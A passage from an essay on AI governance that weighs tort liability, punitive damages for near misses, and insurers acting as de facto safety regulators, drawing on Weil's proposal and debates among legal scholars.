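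The threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, and after a large enough disaster nobody may be left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of many contributors to the report by Trout and colleagues, addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

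Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of harm in a way that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected uninsurable harm was $100 million, so the court would add that amount to the $1 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent such failures before a disaster happens. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 100 times the compensation. The court would also need evidence for the 1 in 10,000 figure, which a predictor trained on everyday errors can't provide. The methods for extrapolating from near misses were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the court could set the award at $10 million or $1 billion.

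### Do insurers make good regulators?

Under strict liability, a court wouldn't need to decide whether the bookkeeping firm should have paid for the $50,000 review. The firm would owe clients for every proven loss, and its insurer could offer a lower premium if the firm added the review. Insurers would in effect set the standard of care, and could update it much faster than courts or legislatures. Their calculations would still omit harm that never leads to a claim.

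CSIS argues that insurers have helped regulate industry for more than a century. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law in much of the US. In 2012, the US and its allies stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance, since ports wouldn't admit uninsured ships. CSIS accepts that it is uncomfortable for private companies to set safety standards when they answer only to their owners and to regulators who mostly watch their finances. But it replies that Congress has usually been too slow to regulate new technology itself.

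Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers reduce risk. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often have better information than government agencies and can reward safer behaviour through prices and policy terms. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk, partly because competitors can benefit from an insurer's safety research without paying for it.

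Car insurance shows a risk of making cover compulsory. Massachusetts required it in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared states over time and found that when these laws led more drivers to buy insurance, traffic deaths rose, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Compulsory cover guarantees that someone can pay the victims, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless the insurer also measures the risk and charges for it.

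Insurers' clearest successes, such as electrical testing and car crash ratings, came when they paid for research into a hazard and could inspect the results. Cyber insurers relied for years on customers' own answers and have achieved much less. Payment agents are closer to the electrical and car cases, because an auditor can count their errors. For an AI system whose mistakes are hard to recognise, such as one that gives legal advice, an insurer may have to rely on the same training certificates and checklists that Williams found in New York's courts.
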